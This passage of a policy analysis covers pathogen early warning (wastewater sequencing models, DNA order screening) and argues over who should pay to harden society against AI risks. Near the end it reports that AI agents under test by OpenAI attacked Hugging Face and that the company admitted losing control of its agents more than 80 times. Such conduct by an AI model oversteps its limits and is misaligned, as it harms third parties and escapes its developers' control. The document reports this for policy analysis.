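False alarms are a problem here too. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems*, which examined similar tools, says the raw signals contain little medical information and are often hard to pick out from noise, so people have to spend time verifying them. Google had this problem with Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches. In the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached about twice the official figure, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015. *Artificial intelligence in early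 warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* attributes the tool's errors partly to overfitting, meaning the model had learned chance patterns in old data.

EPIWATCH also can't detect an outbreak until people become visibly ill and someone writes about it. A virus that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms could reach many countries by then.

### Searching sewage for growing sequences

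Wastewater sequencing could find such a virus earlier, because infected people may shed it before they see a doctor. A laboratory extracts the genetic material from a sewage sample and sequences a very large number of random fragments, called reads. If the pathogen is already known, a computer can match the reads to its genome.

To detect unknown pathogens, the Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium (2021) proposed looking for genetic sequences that become more common over time, an idea it set out in *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health*. A computer splits sequencing reads into short sequences of about 30 to 40 genetic letters and counts each one over time. Sequences from the same spreading organism should increase together, so analysts can group them and piece together its genome. This method could detect a pathogen designed to evade existing tests, because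 the pathogen would still have to multiply to cause a pandemic.

A simple model shows how early this could work:

expected reads per week = n × b × p(t), where p(t) = p₀ × e^(rt)

Here n is the number of reads that the laboratory sequences each week, and p(t) is the share of people who catch the virus that week. It starts at p₀ and grows at rate r. The factor b converts the share of people infected into a share of reads. Adding up the weeks gives n × b × C, where C is the share of people infected so far. If analysts need k reads to recognize the virus, and the alert comes d days after the decisive sample, the share infected by then is:

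C = k / (n × b) × e^(rd)

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated b in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* by comparing sewage data with infection rates. They estimated that if 1% of people caught COVID-19 in a week, between 0.4 and 240 reads per billion would come from the virus, depending on which study's data they used. The table assumes 100 per billion, which makes b equal to 0.00001. It also assumes that infections double every week and that analysts need 100 reads. Each entry is the share of people infected when the alert goes out.

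| Reads per week | Alert after 3 days | Alert after 7 days | Alert after 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.3% | 2% | 8% |
| 10 billion | 0.13% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 100 billion | 0.013% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

In a city of a million people, a laboratory with a billion sequencing reads a week and a seven-day delay would raise the alarm after 20,000 infections. Ten times as many reads would cut that to 2,000, while reporting in three days instead of seven would cut it only to about 13,000. Delay matters more for a virus that spreads faster. If infections doubled every three days, a seven-day delay would multiply them by five.

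The result depends heavily on b. At the lowest measured value, a billion reads a week would contain only about 38 reads from the virus in total, even after everyone in the city had caught it, so the alarm would never sound.

Grimm and colleagues also estimated the cost of a year of monitoring at one site for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. Depending on whose data they used, detecting it by the time 1% of people had been infected would cost between $144,000 and $11.8 million, and detecting it at 0.01% would cost $2 million, $8 million or more than $1 billion. Viruses that spread through feces, such as norovirus, are much cheaper to detect.

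Laboratories can cut costs by enriching a sample, using chemical probes to pick out the genetic material of chosen viruses. In the two studies that tried this, the cost at the 0.01% level fell to $69,100 and $287,000. But the probes covered only about 40 known respiratory viruses, so they might not help detect unfamiliar ones, which is the main reason to sequence everything.

### Wastewater sequencing in practice

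American laboratories already do this routinely through a network called CASPER. They typically sequence about a billion read pairs per sample, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. SecureBio, a nonprofit, now runs the detection project that grew out of the 2021 proposal.

CASPER apparently detected measles from a single child in sewage from more than a million people. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, reports that the laboratory collected the sample two days after the child's symptoms began. But SecureBio (2026) notes that nobody knows how many other measles cases the network missed. Measles also has a known genome, so a few matching reads may be enough to recognize it. Finding an unknown virus by its growth is harder, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Computational threat detection* acknowledges doubts about sensitivity and false positives.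 Engineered viruses may be easier to spot. In *Testing Genetic Engineering Detection with Spike-Ins*, the project's software flagged all three modified viral particles that researchers had added to sewage.

AI is already useful in this work. SecureBio's software flags suspicious sequencing reads for experts to check, and the growing number of flagged reads threatened to overwhelm the staff. General-purpose AI models now handle the clear cases, cutting the human workload by about 80%. Researchers have also trained a specialized model, *METAGENE-1* (2025), on more than 1.5 trillion genetic letters from wastewater.

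As of March 2026, CASPER's fastest time from collecting a sample to notifying a health department was seven days. SecureBio thinks five days is possible, and eventually three with much more funding. Grimm's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a national system in the United States.

Someone still has to act on the alert. In 2013, Israel found poliovirus in one town's sewage and quickly gave people an oral vaccine, and no child there developed paralysis. Israel already had a vaccine and a test for poliovirus. A health department alerted to an unknown sequence would have neither, and its staff may not know how serious the result is. One person interviewed for the Center for Health Security's *MetaBridge* (2026) said the technology is "out in front of public health's resources and expertise".

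### The record of exposure-notification apps

Shah and colleagues also propose a private system for reporting infections and tracking personal risk. Google and Apple built something similar in 2020. Phones with an exposure-notification app exchanged random codes over Bluetooth when they were near each other. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app published their recent codes. Other phones compared these with the codes they had stored and alerted their owners to any match, so the authorities didn't need a list of who had met whom.

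*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the app for England and Wales prevented about 284,000 cases by one method and 594,000 by another in roughly its first three months.

About 28% of people used the app regularly. A warning was possible only if both people in a contact had the app, so it could cover about 8% of contacts if users and non-users mixed at random. Doubling the number of users would have quadrupled that share.

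The app came out in September 2020, eight months after scientists published the virus's genome. A similar app could be ready sooner next time, but it would still need a reliable test, and a new pathogen doesn't have one at first. Letting people report symptoms without a test would be faster, but pranksters could report false infections, and strong privacy protections would make them harder to catch. AI doesn't solve any of these problems in an obvious way.

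### Screening DNA orders

Section 5.7 does not mention DNA synthesis screening, although screening fits the aim of keeping severe harm difficult. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialized companies. TechForge (2026) explains that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, compare orders with lists of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. Google DeepMind warns that these comparisons are becoming less reliable because AI can help design sequences that work like a dangerous one without closely resembling it.

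Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this danger in a study led by Microsoft and published in *Science*. They used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. They warned the software's makers and helped repair it before publishing. The repaired software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful. However, a single missed order might be enough for an attacker.

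The patch protects people only if DNA companies install it. Belfer Center researchers call screening a major gap in American policy because existing rules don't bind every provider. Customers may be able to find a seller that doesn't screen.

Google DeepMind supports a bill in Congress that would make screening mandatory. It is also exploring a version of its SynthID watermark that would mark AI-designed DNA. Like the text watermark, it would not stop an attacker who uses a tool that doesn't add the mark. A more ambitious idea is to predict from a sequence whether it would be harmful even if it resembles nothing on the lists, but Google DeepMind describes this as an unsolved technical problem.

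### What Google and other developers have contributed

Google had done little specifically for biological defense by late 2026. Its main effort is a program that Google DeepMind announced that July with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that is also part of Alphabet. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes more than 15 partnerships with governments, biosecurity organizations and researchers. Combined with TechForge's account, it gives this picture of the main projects:

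| Project | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Released; over 10,000 publications on infectious disease refer to it |
| AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, for cheaper and more accurate sequencing | Research, with one improvement in accuracy so far |
| AlphaGenome for recognizing pathogens | Exploratory |
| SynthID for DNA | Exploratory |
| Antibody design with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Planned |
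| A unit at Isomorphic Labs to design drugs during outbreaks | Set up |

AlphaFold is a major contribution to medicine, but Google DeepMind built it for biology in general. The other projects could become useful, although none was yet protecting the public from an outbreak. Google had more biological defense in operation in 2020, when its exposure-notification system ran on phones around the world.

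The only dollar figure in TechForge's account is a $7 million pledge for infectious-disease research in Asia, and it is unclear which of the two companies made the pledge. Google's charity has spent about five times as much on cybersecurity clinics.

Other developers have promised more. In October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to work on early detection, vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the government will provide £100 million, OpenAI £100 million and Anthropic up to £100 million. Google DeepMind is also a partner, but the government gives no sum for its contribution and says only that the company "will look to provide" access to its models.

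The companies' £200 million consists mainly of computing credits, access to models and technical support, which cost the companies less than their list price. These can't buy sewage samplers or pay nurses, but they could still be valuable for designing drugs or analyzing sequencing data. OpenAI also started its Rosalind Biodefense program in May 2026, which gives trusted developers access to its models for work on pandemic preparedness.

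### How much AI helps attackers so far

Slow defenses are less of a problem if attackers are slow too. Biology is harder to automate than hacking, because someone has to do physical work in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience perform tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They gave 153 participants eight weeks to attempt the tasks. Half could use the internet and leading AI models without safety classifiers, and the other half could use the internet but no AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups considered YouTube the most helpful resource.

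This suggests that the models of summer 2025 did not turn many beginners into capable virologists, but it doesn't rule out that they helped. So few people finished that the result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it to a quarter. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

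The trial also tested only beginners. A trained biologist would need less help with laboratory technique and might gain more from AI's knowledge of the scientific literature. The models it tested are now more than a year old, and AI changes quickly.

Developers disagree about whether their models have reached a dangerous level, partly because each sets its own threshold. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that Google's models had not reached its critical level for biology. Anthropic and OpenAI had both added biological safeguards by the summer of 2025. Neither had proof that its model could help a beginner cause severe harm, but they no longer felt able to rule it out.

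Google DeepMind recommends that the United States keep vaccine factories on standby, set up clinical trial networks in advance and speed up approvals. These proposals are sensible but could take years to carry out, so governments would need to begin well before any developer announces that its model has crossed the biological threshold. Cyber defenses can start later, because software companies can begin using a model to find and patch flaws the same week it crosses the cyber threshold.

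## The objection that hardening shifts AI risk onto the public

Hardening takes money and labor, and AI companies supply only part of either. That is the basis of an objection to the whole idea of societal readiness:

1. AI developers create the added risk, and they profit from the models.
2. Hardening leaves much of the cost with maintainers, operators, governments and users, who also suffer whatever harm still gets through. They didn't choose the risk.
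3. Those who create a risk should bear its cost.
4. Hardening must therefore not become a substitute for restraint by developers.

This four-step version is a reconstruction. Critics usually make only one or two of the points, and more often about Anthropic or OpenAI than about Google. Scoop's opinion piece *Putting The Calamity Makers In Charge* makes the first point about Anthropic: "They manufacture the danger and the cure." Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) come closest to the second in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, where they expect maintainers to absorb much of the burden of AI-found flaws "in unpaid hours rather than in invoices". The third is central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting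 themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

The first three steps show only that developers should pay. A developer could fund all the hardening, compensate every victim and still release whatever it liked. To reach step 4, a critic has to add that money can't make up for some harms. That seems right for severe harm, though not for most scams, where a refund repairs much of the damage.

Critics also tend to treat four separate charges as one: that the burden is unfair, that nobody asked the people who bear it, that developers are tempted to release more when society is better prepared, and that they profit by selling protection. Google fares better against some of these charges than others.

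### Unfair cost

Pesoli and colleagues offer a simple way to see who pays for a fix:

cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

Here C_G is the cost of finding possible flaws with AI, C_V is the cost of checking them, C_R is the cost of preparing patches and tests, and C_T is the cost of the maintainers' own review and release work. N is the number of possible flaws, and π is the share that are real.

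Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool reports 1,000 possible flaws at $2 each, and 200 are real. Checking each report takes half an hour. Each real flaw then takes four hours to write a patch with tests and two hours to review and release it. Skilled work costs $100 an hour.

| Step | Cost | Who pays if the finder sends raw reports | Who pays if the finder sends checked reports with patches |
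|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | $2,000 | Finder | Finder |
| Checking | $50,000 | Maintainers | Finder |
| Patches and tests | $80,000 | Maintainers | Finder |
| Review and release | $40,000 | Maintainers | Maintainers |

Each fix costs $860 whether the finder sends a raw report or also does the checking and patching. A finder who sends raw reports pays about 1% of that, and maintainers spend 8.5 hours on every fix. When the finder checks and patches, maintainers spend two hours. Pesoli and colleagues recommend the second arrangement because it "shifts the externality back to the funded actor" (an externality is a cost that falls on someone else).

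GitHub and Microsoft tried something similar in a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Without that work, the maintainers would have had to find those 99 themselves.

In 2025, Google sent FFmpeg bug reports without patches. In FFmpeg's *fuzzer and security issues*, a developer partly blamed a late release on the "continuous stream of security issues", some of them from Big Sleep. Since July 2026, Google has included patches reviewed by its engineers with eligible OSS-Fuzz reports. The objection that Google imposes an unfair burden is much weaker for those reports.

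Many other reports arrive without such help. Daniel Stenberg and six other volunteers handled 181 reports about curl in 2025, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern, according to Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects, found that AI-assisted reports go through more validation steps.

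Even Google has found the volume of reports hard to manage. On October 1, 2026, amid a surge of AI spam, it paused submissions of product vulnerabilities to its open-source bounty program. Google can afford to look for those flaws itself during the pause, but the maintainers of a volunteer project may not learn about its flaws if they stop taking reports.

The formula also ends when the maintainer releases the fix, so it leaves out the hospital that has to install the fix and the patients whose records an attacker steals before it does. Google pays some of the cost through its cybersecurity clinics, but operators bear most of it.

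### Lack of consent

People can object to a burden even if someone pays them for it. Projects choose to join OSS-Fuzz, and Google withholds AI-written patches from projects whose rules restrict such patches. But Big Sleep can search any public code, and Google's 90-day disclosure deadline applies whether or not the maintainer has agreed to it.

According to TechSpot, Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argues that publishing flaws serves the public good, even if it temporarily adds to maintainers' work. He has a point, because the software's users also have an interest in knowing about its flaws, and a maintainer can't waive that interest for them.

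Consent is a bigger problem when a company releases a model. A hospital patient has no say in whether Google releases one that can write exploits. Tech Policy Press makes a related complaint about the coalition Anthropic formed around Mythos, arguing that workers and watchdogs should have a say in it too. No company could ask everyone affected, so elected governments usually consent on the public's behalf. Google's Fairwind Program gives governments priority as users of the models, but no vote on whether to release them.

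### Moral hazard

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear the loss. Critics of hardening seldom spell out the charge that it creates moral hazard, so the argument here is a reconstruction.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $100 million and cause $3 billion of harm. The developer expects to lose 5% of that $3 billion, or $150 million, through lawsuits and lost customers, so it doesn't release the model. The public then pays for hardening that would halve the harm. The developer's expected loss falls to $75 million, so it releases the model, and the public suffers $1.5 billion of harm that it would otherwise have avoided. The model's benefits to the public might be worth more than that, but the developer would release it even if they weren't.

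Google's own documents allow for such a shift in risk. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends lighter protection for some model weights partly because Google expects society to adapt, and Shah and colleagues expect capability thresholds to change as infrastructure does. Either could be reasonable if the defenses exist, but Google itself judges whether they do.

Google's releases give the objection less support. The company restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners, and it gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders first. There is no public evidence that Google has used society's readiness as a reason to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. An outsider would need to see the company's full safety cases to know whether it has.

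### Commercial interest

Google sells protection against attacks that models like its own make easier. CodeMender and AI Threat Defense are Google Cloud products. Fairwind is open only to Cloud customers, and Google DeepMind directs other applicants to a page on getting started. A hospital that only wanted early access to a defensive model may become a Cloud customer to get it.

Saini, in *AI Openness*, describes a wider pattern among companies that sell fixes for software flaws found by AI. They pool the flaws privately, develop fixes in secret, and deliver them to subscribers or vetted members before the public gets them. They justify this by arguing that attackers can turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. Saini, who works for the open-source organization OpenUK, warns that the security of open-source software will increasingly depend on commercial subscriptions and membership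 schemes.

Google fits this pattern only partly. Patches it sends through OSS-Fuzz go to the project, so everyone can use them, and Chrome's updates are free. Fairwind partners get early access to a model rather than private fixes, although they will presumably use it on their own systems first.

Protection sold for profit can still be useful, just as hospitals benefit from locks and backup generators they buy from companies. But the profit motive gives the seller a reason to exaggerate the danger and to keep the best tools for paying customers. Google also has a reason to prevent attacks, because it would lose business if its cloud became unsafe.

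### Other developers and open-weight models

One reply to the objection is that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever Google does. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, researchers had counted 29 organizations that had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, writes that existing models are capable enough to be useful to attackers, so hospitals would still need to patch their systems even if Google stopped releasing models.

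This is a good argument for hardening, but it doesn't settle who should pay. A developer that pushes ahead makes a capability arrive sooner. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If a capability caused $600 million of harm a year, and a rival would have released it seven months later, the first developer would have added about $350 million of harm, which is only part of the total but still substantial.

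The reply is therefore weaker for a company that leads than for one that follows, and Google's newest models are among the best at finding and patching flaws. Every developer can also point to the others, so accepting that excuse from one would mean accepting it from all of them.

### Flaws that predate AI

AI developers can also say that they didn't create most of the flaws, and that open-source maintainers were short of money long before AI agents appeared. Nick Wellnhofer's experience with libxml2 supports this. According to LWN, a Linux news site, a researcher at a security company sent him a report without a patch. It concerned a kind of bug that he had already fixed about 100 times and didn't consider critical to security.

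According to OSnews, Wellnhofer said libxml2 was never supposed to be widely used. Apple made it a core part of its operating systems, Google followed, and Microsoft now uses it too. These companies relied on an unpaid maintainer to deal with the security problems.

The curl project is better off. Stenberg told heise that he works on it full time because customers pay his employer, wolfSSL, for support. But heise's *Comment* complains that large companies are mostly missing from the project's donors, who include about 950 backers on one site and 250 on another.

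The age of a flaw doesn't fully excuse AI developers, because a bug that only a few experts could find after months of work becomes much more dangerous once a cheap agent can find it in an afternoon. The reply also gives Google a different reason to pay. Google has built products on libxml2 and FFmpeg, so it owes their maintainers something as a user of their work, regardless of what it owes them as an AI developer.

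### Defense as a public good

A patch for an open-source library protects everyone who installs it, including companies that paid nothing towards it, so each company is tempted to let the others pay. Economists call such a patch a public good, and governments often fund public goods because markets supply too little of them. In October 2026, Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, called for more funding in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (2026). A large share of websites had suddenly gone down in an episode involving PHP, which powers nearly 70% of the web.

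The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* challenges step 4 of the objection. It argues that the American government and AI companies put heavy resources into restricting access to models while underfunding defenses that would last. Restricting access also concentrates control over AI in a few companies. On this view, more restraint by developers could leave the public with less power and less protection.

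Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made the best-known case for defensive technology in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, preferably without giving anyone central control. His examples covered the three fields in Section 5.7 (biology, cybersecurity and information) and physical defenses such as resilient infrastructure. He was also an early admirer of Community Notes.

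Buterin, a leading advocate of defensive technology, accepts much of the objection's conclusion, since he supports restraint as well as defense. In a follow-up essay in 2025, he supported liability rules for AI. If these proved too weak, he favored having a way to cut the world's AI computing power by at least 90% for a year or two at a critical moment.

Governments have to organize defense because it is a public good, but they can still make developers pay for it. The United States, for example, has financed its oil-spill fund partly through a tax on each barrel of oil.

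### Hardening in addition to safeguards

Shah and colleagues propose readiness in addition to their other safeguards and don't suggest dropping any. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reason to build resilience as well: safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents. This reply describes the 2025 paper accurately.

The strategy offers less assurance about the future. Shah and colleagues worry about a "race to the bottom on safety due to competitive pressures". A company under such pressure could use better defenses as a reason to loosen its own safeguards, and the paper doesn't rule that out. Google could resolve this by committing to count society's defenses only as an extra margin of safety.

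Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside partly because these "often require new norms or institutions", which are hard for a developer to supply, but hardening needs them too. Someone has to decide who pays maintainers, how long a device maker must provide updates, and how fast a hospital has to install them. The researchers also write that society will need time to build norms, laws and incentives against misuse.

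One possible answer is that hardening has a technical part, such as writing patches, that a developer can do alone. That is a fair reason to include it in the plan. But if the plan leaves out the institutions, a developer can't assume in a safety case that those institutions will do their job.

### Liability

Governments could make developers pay some of the cost in several ways, which differ in when developers pay and what someone has to prove first.

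| Remedy | When the developer pays | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | After the harm | That the developer is legally responsible for it |
| Levy | Every year | How much the developer earns or how much computing power it uses |
| Release conditional on fixes | Before release, through delay | That operators have installed the fixes |
| Duty to support patching | When a flaw comes to light | That the developer's help was good enough |

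California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a prominent test of liability. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

California sued OpenAI in November. The state calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of deceptive claims about safety, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). In the complaint, the California Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

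California is seeking civil penalties, an injunction and abatement, in which a court makes the defendant remove a hazard or pay for its removal. Abatement is the most relevant to hardening. In 2019, three companies settled a California nuisance case over lead paint for $305 million, which local governments could use to make homes safer. A court could in principle order an AI company to pay for patching in the same way.

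But this case concerns OpenAI's own agents, so the state doesn't have to deal with a criminal user between the company and the harm. If a gang used a Gemini model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to show which model the gang used and why Google was at fault for the attack. Even Google had to infer AI's role from the style of the code when it first identified a zero-day exploit written with AI's help.

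Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI makes a wider mix of claims. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten, including two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance. Product liability can be easier to prove than negligence because a court may consider only whether the product was defective, not whether the company was careless.

Liability is the most direct answer to moral hazard. In the earlier example, raising the developer's share of the harm from 5% to 10% would make releasing the model unprofitable even after hardening. Liability works less well for the worst harms, though, because a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of liability for a disaster that cost a hundred times the company's value would deter it no more than the threat of liability for one that just bankrupted it.

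### Levies, release conditions and patching duties

A levy would raise money without anyone having to trace an attack to a model. Companies currently choose how much to give. The Atlantic Council, a policy institute, calls such commitments "a genuine start" and cites the $12.5 million that Google and other companies gave through the Linux Foundation for fixing flaws. Google alone spent more than that on bounties for finding flaws in 2025, paying over $17 million, according to Pesoli and colleagues.

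If a full-time post costs $150,000 a year, a half-time engineer for each of the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws would cost about $51 million a year. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) concludes that maintainers can't bear the increase in reports "without targeted financial and operational support". A levy on developers could provide that support every year. It would do little to encourage caution, because a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one, and developers of open-weight models in other countries might not pay at all.

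Governments could also require fixes before a model's wide release. A developer would first run its model on important software, report the flaws it found, and wait until, say, 80% of hospitals had installed the critical patches. Bernardi and colleagues similarly recommend staged release to give society more time to adapt. Fairwind is a voluntary version that gives defenders a fixed head start of about two weeks for one model, but it doesn't test whether they have finished.

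The test would need a measure of society's defenses that the developer doesn't control. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring resilience to inform decisions about AI risk, by defining the outcome and then designing indicators for it. This remedy addresses consent better than the others, because a public body would set the condition. But the slowest hospitals could delay a useful model for everyone, and the delay would achieve little if a rival released an equally capable model first.

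A duty to support patching would require an AI developer that finds a flaw to check it, write a patch and help the maintainer release it. Google already does much of this for some OSS-Fuzz projects. But if the duty covered only flaws that the developer finds, the easiest way to comply would be to stop looking. Governments could avoid this by tying the duty to the release of a capable model, so that the developer would have to help maintainers with flaws that anyone finds using it. Maintainers would then need to know which model was used to find each flaw, which attackers won't disclose.
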